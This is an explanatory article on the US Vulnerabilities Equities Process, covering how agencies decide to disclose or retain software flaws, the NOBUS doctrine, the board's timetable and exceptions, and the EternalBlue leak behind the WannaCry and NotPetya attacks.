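# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the defend-or-exploit conflict in security agencies

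## What is a zero-day, and why would a government keep one secret?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how the United States government decides what to do with flaws that its agencies find in software and hardware. The agencies can disclose a flaw to the product's maker, who can then fix it for every user, or retain it, keeping it secret for spying, police work or attack. The government issued the public charter for these decisions, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017. Under it, agencies disclose unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. "Equities" is the official word for the stakes that different agencies have in the outcome. For example, an intelligence agency loses a tool when the maker fixes a flaw, but until then a department that runs a payments system stays exposed. Any government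 office that learns of weaknesses in artificial intelligence models faces a similar choice between telling the developer and keeping the weaknesses secret.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a company sells a program that offices and hospitals use to share files. Each message sent to the program begins with a number giving the message's length, but a programmer forgot to make the program check that number against the real length. A stranger who sends an oversized message can therefore write data into parts of the computer's memory that should be off limits, and with some skill can make the computer run their own commands. This mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner does not permit. The code that sends the oversized message and takes control is an exploit, though not every vulnerability allows one.

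A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched, meaning the maker hasn't issued a change that removes it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix the problem (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025, *Crash (exploit) and burn*). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), by Google's threat analysts, uses a slightly different definition, counting a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a public patch came out. That count can therefore include flaws the maker already knew about, and it leaves out any that a government holds but has never used.

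The researcher reports the flaw to the maker. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the steps that follow, which are fairly standard. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and makers work together. The maker's analysts check that the report is correct and prioritize it against their other work. Engineers write and test a patch. The maker publishes the patch with a notice describing the flaw, and the people who run the program install it.

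A patch protects only the users who install it. Suppose it comes out in May, and one hospital installs it that night while another waits until August because it cannot easily take its systems down. For those three months, the second hospital is no safer than it was in March. It may well be in more danger, since anyone can now compare the patched program with the old one and find the mistake. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an "n-day". Charrier and colleagues describe a shrinking gap between the public disclosure of n-days and their widespread exploitation by multiple groups.

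### Telling the maker first

The researcher in this story practised coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch, and publishes afterwards. If the researcher had published in March, attackers would have known about the flaw before users had a fix, but keeping quiet would have left users exposed to whoever found it next. CERT/CC does not think any formula minimises the harm, and calls disclosure a "wicked problem".

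Many finders do this alone. Others bring in a coordinator, a third party who checks reports, finds the right person at the company and keeps everyone to a schedule. A coordinator is most useful when the maker does not answer, the finder and maker are in dispute, or many companies use the same faulty component in their products. CERT/CC has done this work since it began in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Many countries have their own computer emergency response teams that do similar work.

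Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has a patch ready. It will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. *Disclosure Timing* gives further grounds for publishing early, such as a maker denying that the flaw exists. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the companies that build on the product, sends a reminder and publishes anyway, according to its *Overview of the Coordination Process*. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has a 90-day deadline.

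CERT/CC has a practical reason for publishing flaws that nobody can yet fix. In its experience, finders who see no responsible channel often feel they have to go public themselves to force the maker to act, and what they release often includes a working exploit.

The period before publication is also less secret than it might sound. CERT/CC generally shares what it knows with anyone it trusts who can help, including makers whose products turn out to be unaffected, outside experts, its own sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. It warns that leaks become more likely as more people join and as the wait gets longer. It also tells participants to expect others to find the same vulnerability: "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too."

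### What a government gains from silence

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it, publish it, give or sell it to the maker, or sell it to someone else, such as a broker, a defence contractor or a criminal network. An agency that finds the file-sharing flaw has most of these options. For a government, the Council says, the choice is between revealing the flaw and keeping it for intelligence gathering and offensive operations.

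Intelligence agencies want flaws because good encryption is hard to break but often easy to bypass. The recipient has to read the message on a phone or computer, and an agency with access to that device can read it too. In *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 essay on American signals intelligence, Buchanan describes how an intruder can then record keystrokes and whatever is on the screen, make the access hard to remove, and spread to other machines on the same network. A zero-day makes this possible even against people who install every patch on the day it appears.

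Police want the same access. Buchanan reports that the FBI has hacked thousands of people around the world, keeps its own zero-day exploits, and has dropped some prosecutions to avoid revealing its techniques to the defendants. Governments have also used zero-days for sabotage. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, contained at least five, which was unprecedented for a single operation.

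These are real benefits, but Buchanan points out that a deceptive email is frequently enough to get into a system without a zero-day. DeSombre Bernsen ties the need for zero-days or other custom-made tools to high-value targets that are hard to reach. The value of a secret flaw therefore depends heavily on whom the agency is trying to spy on and what other ways in it has, and outsiders rarely know either.

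### Where the flaws come from

American intelligence agencies look for flaws themselves. Leaked documents revealed that one method was to intercept the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, in the hope that a failure would point to an exploitable flaw. The agencies also buy flaws, and Buchanan describes a secret US programme for buying zero-days. DeSombre Bernsen traces how the search for flaws has grown over twenty years into a billion-dollar international services industry. The sellers include large American contractors such as L3Harris and ManTech, and small firms in Israel, Spain, Singapore and elsewhere.

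Someone who finds a flaw but knows nobody in government usually needs a middleman to sell it. DeSombre Bernsen told the Lawfare podcast that this is where the trade gets "a little bit more sketchy", because middlemen sell to other middlemen and the finder may never learn who ends up using the flaw. She finds that middlemen with government connections raise prices in the market that serves the United States and its closest intelligence partners, and that they erode trust between buyers and sellers. Her evidence is mostly interviews, which is perhaps the best available on firms that avoid publicity. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, judged her account of the American side excellent because she had talked to researchers, officials and company leaders. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) tries to map the middlemen's roles, starting from the premise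 that they still confound researchers and policymakers.

When a government buys a flaw, at least one outsider, the seller, also knows about it, and the government often cannot tell who else does. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments "can almost never be sure" that a capability is theirs alone.

Recorded attacks give some sense of how many parties now have zero-days. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They could attribute 42 of the 90. The Record, in *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), reports that 18 were definitely or probably attributed to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, and 15 to state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues attributed another nine to financially motivated groups. It was the first year in which they attributed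 more to spyware vendors than to state groups. The count includes only zero-days that someone caught in use, so it misses those that the most careful attackers used undetected, and the analysts think better concealment may be lowering some of their numbers.

### Two missions, one set of products

Among American agencies, this is hardest for the National Security Agency (NSA), because it has two jobs. One is foreign signals intelligence, which the NSA describes in *Mission Is Just The Beginning* as intelligence derived from the electronic signals and systems that foreign targets use. The other is cybersecurity, which means protecting "national security systems", roughly the networks that hold classified information or that the military and the intelligence agencies depend on. The NSA is also part of the Department of War, and it says in *Mission & Combat Support* that it enables computer network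 operations. The two jobs are not wholly separate, since the NSA Cybersecurity page lists combined defence and offence operations with government partners among the defensive side's functions.

The defensive mission covers only national security systems. That excludes hospital file servers and household laptops, though both may run the same software as a military office. An agency that weighed a flaw only by its own defensive mission would therefore ignore the risk to most of the people affected.

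For much of the twentieth century, the two jobs seldom conflicted. Buchanan gives the example of two Second World War cipher machines, Germany's Enigma and the United States' SIGABA. The Allies could attack Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Today governments everywhere run the same operating systems, and terrorists carry the same phones as everyone else. If a foreign ministry and an American defence supplier both run the file-sharing program, the NSA can use the flaw to read the ministry's files, and a foreign intelligence service can use it to read the supplier's. The May patch stops both agencies from using the flaw.

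Buchanan notes that an agency can still use a disclosed flaw against targets who are slow to patch. Hacking can also serve defence, for instance when an agency breaks into a foreign service's network to learn what that service is planning. The conflict between defending and exploiting is also sharper for some countries than for others. A state with few computers to protect, such as North Korea, gives up little by leaving software flaws unfixed, whereas the United States has about as much to lose as any country.

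### "Nobody but us"

The NSA handles this conflict with an approach called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The agency aims to help close the weaknesses that other countries could use while keeping those that only the United States can. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but still takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. If the agency judges that nobody else could exploit it, Hayden said, it has no ethical or legal duty to try to get the flaw patched.

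Buchanan describes a possible example. Much of the world's encrypted traffic has relied on Diffie-Hellman, a method in which the two sides agree on a very large prime number, and a great many systems use the same few primes. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack about one such prime a year, and cracking just one would expose the traffic on two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that firms use for remote access. Few governments could afford such a machine. It is not publicly known whether the NSA ever cracked a prime this way.

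The file-sharing flaw, by contrast, can be exploited with an oversized message, which doesn't require four acres of computers. Any competent programmer who knows where the mistake is can do the rest, so the United States has the flaw to itself only as long as no one else finds or buys it. Buchanan reads Hayden's idea of NOBUS broadly enough to include flaws like this, where the label is a bet that no one else knows about them, and the idea looks weakest in these cases.

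Buchanan argued in 2017 that the era of NOBUS was ending because rivals had become more skilled and the wider use of encryption was closing off the easier kinds of collection. In one case, if the commonly assumed account is correct, the NSA placed a backdoor in equipment made by Juniper, a networking company, and another country found and used it. The NSA also lost control of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit it had reportedly kept for five years. Buchanan relied on public information and acknowledged that the agency might have developed new advantages he could not see.

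Later work mostly supports his view, at least for flaws in common software. DeSombre Bernsen finds that "bug collisions", in which separate parties hold the same flaw, are increasing, and she counts them among her reasons for doubting that any government's holdings are unique. Charrier and colleagues think that Chinese espionage groups, which once guarded their exploits closely, have become better at sharing them with one another. In March 2026 they also forecast that attackers would use AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits faster. None of these findings gives the odds for a particular flaw, so an official deciding whether to keep the file-sharing flaw secret would still have to guess how soon somebody else will send that oversized message.

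## How does the US government decide whether to disclose a flaw?

An agency that finds a zero-day reports it to a group of agencies called the Equities Review Board and recommends either disclosing or retaining it. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on security and foreign policy. The executive branch wrote the first version of these rules in secret between 2008 and 2010, let them lapse, and published most of the current version in 2017.

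### A policy that fell out of use

Some of the pressure for a procedure came from within the NSA. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) reports that some zero-days were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell the makers of the affected products about them.

Schwartz and Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the NSC, trace the government-wide process to a directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008 (*Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2016). The directive required several departments to write a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American information systems. The planners noticed that a single flaw could matter to both offense and defense, and they recommended a common process for such cases. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote one during 2008 and 2009, and the finished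 document is dated 16 February 2010.

The redacted copy of that document, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), already contains much of the current process. Agencies had to submit any flaw that was "both newly discovered and not publicly known". The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, then the agency's defensive arm, handled the paperwork. Experts from the interested agencies worked out a recommendation, and the review board decided by majority vote if its members could not agree. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before the start date, although the drafters expected them to volunteer old ones that posed especially significant risks.

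The agencies then largely stopped following the procedure. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, later told WIRED that they had not been communicating with one another as the policy required. He thought they had probably been disclosing flaws by default anyway. Schwartz and Knake found the lapse troubling because little in the policy would prevent another one.

The public did not learn about this until Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013 and reporters began asking about the government's use of zero-days. That December, a panel appointed by Obama, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, recommended that NSC staff manage a regular interagency review. The panel said the government should generally get zero-days patched quickly, but could use one "in rare instances" and "briefly" for high-priority intelligence, after senior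 officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the case. The panel's report did not mention that the government already had a process for this.

### Heartbleed and the lawsuit

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News alleged that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and exploited it. The government denied this and, for the first time, described its disclosure policy. According to *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), the National Security Council said that officials should not withhold flaws from the public without "a clear national security or law enforcement need".

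Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed Understanding When We Disclose Cyber Vulnerabilities*, listed what he wanted to know when an agency asked to keep a flaw secret. He asked how widely core infrastructure relied on the product, how much harm an enemy or a criminal group could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. To weigh the case for secrecy, he asked how badly the government needed the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. He also asked whether an agency could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", but that the process was biased toward disclosure.

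The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith responded the same day in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014). He called the post admirable but thought it implied a policy that fell short of what the Review Group had recommended. The wording supports his reading, since the panel wanted exploitation to be rare and brief, whereas Daniel said only that disclosure was right "in the majority of cases". Schwartz and Knake thought it was unclear whether Daniel's questions bound anyone else, because he had listed them as the ones he personally would ask.

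The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act on 6 May 2014 and sued on 1 July. According to EFF, the government at first claimed that the process was too secret for it to release even a word, although officials had already discussed it with the press. The first documents the government released all appeared to date from 2010 or earlier, and EFF inferred that the White House had done little to "reinvigorate" the process, despite its claim. That evidence is fairly weak, because Daniel had described the revival as carrying out existing policy, which wouldn't necessarily need a new document.

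The redacted copy came out in September 2015 and a largely unredacted one in January 2016. That March, after reading the document in private, Judge Richard Seeborg let the NSA withhold the rest. Courthouse News reported that the withheld parts included the names of some officials and small government offices involved in the decisions.

The White House published the current charter on 15 November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release to general calls for transparency and to allegations that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld. New America's Open Technology Institute, which had long campaigned to reform what it called a highly secretive process, welcomed the extra information in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

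### Who sits on the board

The board's membership was secret under the 2010 policy, but the US government's charter names ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense (now called the Department of War). Some members bring several components. Justice includes the FBI, for instance, and Defense includes US Cyber Command and the NSA's defensive and signals intelligence sides. Other agencies can join when a flaw affects them. The board meets monthly, or sooner if something urgent comes up.

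The NSA is the executive secretariat. It takes in submissions, notifies the other agencies, helps organise their discussions, records each decision and writes an annual report. The charter requires the secretariat to be "neutral and independent", though the NSA does the work under the authority of the Secretary of Defense. Schwartz and Knake had wanted to give the job to Homeland Security, partly because the NSA's role created an appearance of conflict.

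The VEP Director, a White House official on the NSC staff, ranks above the secretariat and is responsible for making the process work. The director can move the secretariat to another agency if the head of that agency agrees.

### What an agency has to submit

Under the charter, an agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government found the zero-day after 16 February 2010. Older flaws are still exempt, although agencies can submit them. A flaw is "publicly known" if the product's maker is aware of it or if anyone can find information about it in public sources. A flaw that the maker knows about but has not yet patched therefore falls outside the process, even if an agency could go on exploiting it for months.

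Some other ways into a computer do not count as vulnerabilities for this purpose, such as insecure settings that a device's owner chose for convenience, ordinary features that an intruder misuses, and the lack of any security in a product's design. An agency can keep and use knowledge of these without asking the board.

The submission describes the flaw, identifies the affected products and recommends disclosure or retention. The agency must file it "as soon as is practicable" after deciding that the flaw meets the test. This is the loosest time limit in the process, and an agency could spend weeks studying a flaw before the later deadlines start.

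The NSA also takes responsibility for flaws in cryptographic functions it has approved and in government-made equipment it has certified. Whoever finds such a flaw reports it to the NSA, which then submits it.

### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter sets out the board's considerations as questions, in four groups. In paraphrase, they include the following:

- On defence: how widely do people use the product, and how much do they rely on its security? What access does an attacker need, and how likely are attackers to find the flaw? If the maker issues a patch, will enough users install it to make up for what attackers learn from it?
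- On intelligence, law enforcement and operations: how valuable is the flaw now, and how valuable might it become? Does it help against high-priority targets? Could the agency get the same benefit in another way, and would disclosure expose its sources or methods?
- On commerce: if people learned that the government had known about the flaw, how would that affect its relations with industry?
- On foreign partners: how would the same revelation affect relations with other countries?

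The defensive list is the longest and covers most of what an outside security specialist would ask. The questions on commerce and foreign partners are much narrower and concern the damage to the government's relationships if its knowledge of the flaw were revealed. They don't directly address how the flaw might harm companies or people abroad, though the defensive questions would capture some of that harm.

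The published charter assigns no weights to these answers. It calls for "repeatable techniques or methodologies" where practical, and mentions how common the product is, how much people depend on it and how severe the flaw is. Two conscientious officials could give identical answers and still disagree about what to do. The vote is meant for such disagreements, but the public text does not specify the majority required.

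### The timetable for one flaw

Suppose an NSA analyst, rather than an outside researcher, finds the missing length check in the file-sharing program. The agency submits the flaw on Monday 2 March 2026, and the secretariat acknowledges it that day. If every step takes as long as the charter allows and the board meets on 25 March, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
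| The NSA submits the flaw | As soon as practicable | 2 March |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day | 3 March |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | 5 business days | 10 March |
| Experts discuss any objections | 7 business days | 19 March |
| The board decides | No fixed limit; monthly meetings | 25 March |
| A losing agency gives notice that it contests the decision | 5 business days | 1 April |
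| The NSA tells the maker, if the decision is to disclose | 7 business days, when possible | 10 April |

The NSA recommends keeping the flaw secret because a foreign ministry runs the program. Homeland Security objects that hundreds of American hospitals run it too. The experts agree that the flaw is easy to exploit and that the maker could fix it with a few lines of code. They also learn that the NSA already has another way into the ministry. The board votes to disclose, and the NSA accepts the result.

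The agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker, since that agency presumably knows the most about the flaw, but it can ask another agency to do so. In this case the maker hears about the flaw 39 days after the submission. It would have heard sooner if all the agencies had agreed at the start, because the board would only have had to ratify their recommendation. The charter provides for a shorter timetable in such cases but doesn't specify the number of days.

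The NSA then has to check what the maker does. If the maker refuses to act or moves too slowly, the government "may take other mitigation steps". The charter has no equivalent to CERT/CC's rule of publishing after 45 days, so a slow maker does not face the same pressure from a deadline.

### The same flaw, kept secret

Now suppose the NSA has no other way into the ministry, whose files are the best available source on a planned attack. On 25 March the board votes to retain the flaw. Homeland Security still thinks the hospitals matter more, and by 1 April it notifies the secretariat of its objection and the reasons for it. The dispute moves to the NSC's committees. The charter gives them no deadline, and the maker learns nothing while they deliberate. This also applies when an agency contests a decision to disclose, so an agency that wants secrecy gets it for as long as the dispute lasts.

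The committees side with the NSA. The agency can now use the flaw, but it still has to discuss with the other members how to reduce the risk. They might advise the hospitals to change a setting without saying why. The charter also lists intermediate options, such as restricting how the government uses the flaw, telling allied governments at a classified level, or informing the maker indirectly. Some of these would protect part of the public while the NSA kept its access, although a warning to the hospitals could help an attacker guess where to look.

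The board must review the decision again within a year, by March 2027, and then every year until the agency discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public or something else removes the danger. The number of renewals is unlimited, so the board could let the agency keep a flaw secret for ten years, although the White House calls retention temporary.

An attack by someone else would make the agencies reconsider sooner. If the NSA discovers in September that criminals are using this flaw to break into hospitals, it must tell the secretariat immediately, and the agencies must begin a new discussion by the next business day. Even then, they can agree on other measures to limit the harm instead of disclosing the flaw. The rule also depends on somebody noticing the intrusions.

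### Flaws that bypass the board

Some exceptions speed up disclosure. People who find a flaw while doing security research or responding to an attack do not have to wait for the board if they intend to disclose it quickly. This makes sense because a defender who wants a patch has little reason to spend weeks consulting other agencies.

Other exceptions let an agency keep a flaw from the board's review. The charter mentions agreements with partners and sensitive operations, but leaves the details to a classified annex. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them directly to the chair of the board. The other members get the number of excepted flaws from each agency, so they might notice a sudden rise but could not judge any particular case.

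Agreements with partners can include non-disclosure agreements with private companies, so they can cover firms that sell exploits. A seller would want one because a patch would make the exploit less useful to its other customers. Schwartz and Knake argued in 2016 that agencies should never sign such agreements. They wanted the government to buy exclusive rights, including the right to disclose, since a seller who keeps those rights could sell the same flaw to a hostile state. The charter, published seventeen months later, still allows these agreements to limit what the government discloses.

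### The San Bernardino iPhone

The FBI ran into this problem in 2016. Two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, and the FBI wanted to read the data on an iPhone one of them had used. It went to court to make Apple help unlock the phone, and Apple resisted. The FBI then paid an outside party for a way to unlock it and dropped the case.

*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016) argues that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw. The FBI said it could not put the flaw through the VEP because it had bought the use of the method but not the rights to its technical details. This happened before the charter, but the charter does not clearly prevent it from happening again. An agency has to describe a vulnerability to submit it, and it cannot do so if it never learns how its purchased tool works.

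Breaking into the phone may still have been justified. Schwartz and Knake point out that many technical experts strongly preferred this kind of "lawful hacking" to a law forcing companies to build in back doors. It is harder to say whether the FBI should have insisted on the details as part of the purchase. That might have raised the price or driven the seller away, and the public record doesn't show which.

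### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

Critics suspected that flaws the government bought from third parties were not reviewed. The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016) interpreted the redacted policy to mean that such flaws "need not be put through the process". When its reporter asked the FBI's general counsel, Jim Baker, about this in April 2016, he called it "a legitimate thing to ask about" and promised to look into it. His office later referred the reporter to the White House, where an NSC spokesman declined to comment on the specifics.

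The Intercept may have read too much into the document. The readable part of the exemption in the September 2015 copy covers flaws found through open, unclassified research that the government sponsors, and redactions hide several of the neighbouring items. Schwartz and Knake, who had seen the process from inside the White House, described it as covering flaws that the government "discovered or purchased". The public text of the 2017 charter does not exempt flaws just because the government bought them. But a buyer can still get a similar result by signing a non-disclosure agreement, so a narrower version of the criticism still applies.

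Rob Joyce, who had succeeded Daniel as cybersecurity coordinator, gave the government's general reply in a White House statement, which Sauter (2017) published in *Document*. Joyce said that the charter clarified which flaws agencies submit, and that the board included departments with defensive and commercial interests. He predicted that articles would make "breathless claims" of massive stockpiles, and said the claims were untrue. He also rejected disclosing every flaw. He compared this to unilateral disarmament, because criminals and rival states would keep looking for flaws and using them.

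Joyce's statement makes a reasonable case for a process that sometimes chooses secrecy. It is less helpful on the exceptions, because a broad membership protects the public only when the members get to see the flaw. The classified exceptions do little damage to the rule if agencies use them a few times a year for delicate operations with allies, but if most purchased exploits come with a non-disclosure agreement, the board is reviewing only part of what the government holds. The public text is consistent with either possibility. The counts that agencies give the board would help settle the question, but the charter does not require anyone to publish them.

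### Policy, statute and the position in 2026

The VEP is an executive branch policy, so a president could rewrite or abandon it without asking Congress. In 2016 Schwartz and Knake described the original document as an agreement among the participating agencies, with few consequences for any that stayed out, and urged Obama to replace it with an executive order. The White House chose a charter instead. The charter applies to all government personnel and contractors, but it lists no penalty for failing to submit a flaw. It also cannot override the powers that statutes give to agency heads.

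Congress has focused on reporting. A December 2019 law requires intelligence officials to tell Congress how many flaws go through the process and how many the government discloses, but it leaves the decisions to the executive branch. EFF obtained the old policy under the Freedom of Information Act, although the NSA used the act's exemptions to withhold parts of it. Neither law requires an agency to disclose a particular flaw to the maker of the affected product.

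As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that the government has amended or replaced the charter. Healey and Daniel, writing on 21 September, still treated the VEP as the American process. They called for changes because they expect AI to find far more vulnerabilities. Officials may be able to handle a modest number of flaws with a monthly meeting and several rounds of consultation, but it's hard to see how they could consider thousands individually.

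The government has also set up a separate channel for repairing flaws. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026, under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with companies that volunteer, and they use the most capable AI models available to find, confirm and fix flaws in critical infrastructure.

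## What happened when the NSA lost control of EternalBlue?

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years before someone stole it. In April 2017, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. By the end of June, attackers working for North Korea and Russia had used it in attacks that disrupted hospitals, ports and factories around the world. Governments that retain a flaw usually worry that someone else will find it too, but these attackers could copy the NSA's work instead of finding the flaw themselves.

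### Five years of use

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in May 2017, in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. They remembered the tool as extraordinarily productive, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". At first it crashed target computers so often that it earned the nickname EternalBlueScreen, after the blue error screen that Windows shows when it fails. During that early period, the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target.

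Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee described the worry that a target might notice the exploit and turn it against the United States, and that anyone with a foothold in the Department of Defense's network could then compromise all of it. The agency kept using the tool even though it understood the danger fairly well.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the NSA had a say in the decision to withhold the flaw. Until the interagency review restarted in the spring of 2014, the NSA made such decisions through its own internal process. No public document shows whether the Equities Review Board considered this flaw. At a White House briefing in December 2017, a reporter asked Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, whether the government had withheld it. Bossert did not answer the question, but said he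 believed it predated the administration.

### The Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted exploits for products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet (Fortune, 2016). They offered the rest of their collection to the highest bidder and released more of it over the following months, according to *Buckeye*, a report by Symantec, a security company that tracked the tools.

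Nobody has publicly established how the tools left the NSA. Some officials in Washington feared that another insider like Edward Snowden had leaked them, and others suspected that Russia had hacked the agency's headquarters. By September 2016 the leaders of the FBI's investigation doubted both ideas, according to Fortune. Former officials told the Post that the leaked tools were identical to ones that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had allegedly taken home with a huge amount of other classified material. They could not explain how the Shadow Brokers would have got them from him.

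The August release set off a long discussion in the Obama administration. One former official said that the exploits had by then lost much of their intelligence value, so the administration decided that the NSA should warn the makers of the affected products. The NSA eventually told Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch, MS17-010, on 14 March 2017. The date of the warning isn't public. If the NSA warned Microsoft in August, the company took seven months to produce a patch. If the NSA waited until the winter, it was gambling that the group did not have the agency's best Windows exploit.

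In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released their last large cache. It contained EternalBlue, two related exploits called EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, and DoublePulsar, a back door that gives an intruder continued access to a computer. The exploits were finished, so even a novice could use them. If the cache had only described the flaw, a criminal would have needed time and skill to write an exploit.

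### Why nobody had to click

Many attacks require the victim to do something, such as open an attachment or type a password into a fake website. The file-sharing part of Windows accepts messages from other computers even when nobody is at the keyboard. If a flaw in that part lets an attacker take control of the machine by sending it a message, the attacker needs only a network connection to it.

This makes a worm possible. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Once it takes over a machine, that machine sends the same message to every other machine it can reach. If each infected computer infects one more every ten minutes, the number of infections keeps doubling, and a single infection becomes about 260,000 in three hours. Real outbreaks slow down as they run into patched machines and firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic. Still, if a hospital needs half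 a day to work out what is happening, the worm has probably infected most of its unpatched computers by then.

The NSA had used EternalBlue against chosen targets. The people behind WannaCry combined it with code that made it spread by itself, a use the agency had never intended.

### WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) later reported more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. According to CyberScoop, a Chinese security firm said the attack had struck nearly 30,000 enterprises in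 China.

The attackers earned very little. CyberScoop reported that their bitcoin accounts had received about $54,000 by the Monday, and victims soon learned that paying did not unlock their files. When the US government blamed North Korea that December, Bossert said he thought the attack was meant to cause havoc and the money was a side benefit. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017) quotes him as writing that the attack had "cost billions".

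The National Audit Office's study of the health service in England is the best account of the harm in any one place. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of the country's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Another 46 reported disruption, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The ransomware also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500.

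These figures are incomplete. Nobody counted diverted ambulances or cancelled appointments with family doctors, and when the auditors reported in October 2017, the health service had not calculated the cost of the attack. A year later the Department of Health and Social Care estimated it at about £92 million. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but they could only have reported harm that they noticed and traced to the attack.

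The attack could easily have been worse, but on the Friday evening a security researcher found and activated a "kill-switch". WannaCry tried to contact a particular internet domain before locking a device, and once the domain responded, the malware stopped locking devices. Bossert credited good preparation for the light damage in the United States but admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky".

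### NotPetya

The second attack, NotPetya, came on 27 June, six weeks after the first. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it started in Ukraine, through a back door that the attackers had planted in a popular accounting program. Segal (2018) reports that it then reached about 200,000 computers around the world because of the Windows flaw that the NSA leak had exposed. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could reach computers that had been patched against the flaw.

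The United States, Britain and several allies attributed the attack to Russia. In February 2018 the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage at "billions of dollars", without giving a total. The usual estimate is $10 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, which publishes research on unconventional conflict, tried to break that estimate down and traced about $3.6 billion to losses in Ukraine and to insurance data on companies such as the drug maker Merck, before counting shipping and delivery firms. In late 2017 the security company Cybereason counted only $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported so far. The true figure could well be around $10 billion, since many firms never publish their losses, but the public evidence covers much less than that.

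Damage to individual organizations is easier to check. NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccines from a US national stockpile. US officials said several American hospitals could not create electronic records for more than a week, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project.

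Sources disagree about where the damage fell. Axios cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of it was in Ukraine, but the Irregular Warfare Initiative puts Ukraine's share at no more than $560 million of the $10 billion, or under 6%. ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than money.

### The patch that users did not install

These attacks were possible because the NSA kept the flaw secret for years and lost the exploit, and because many users had not installed the March patch. Each of these failures has a different remedy, and people tend to emphasize the failures that others are responsible for.

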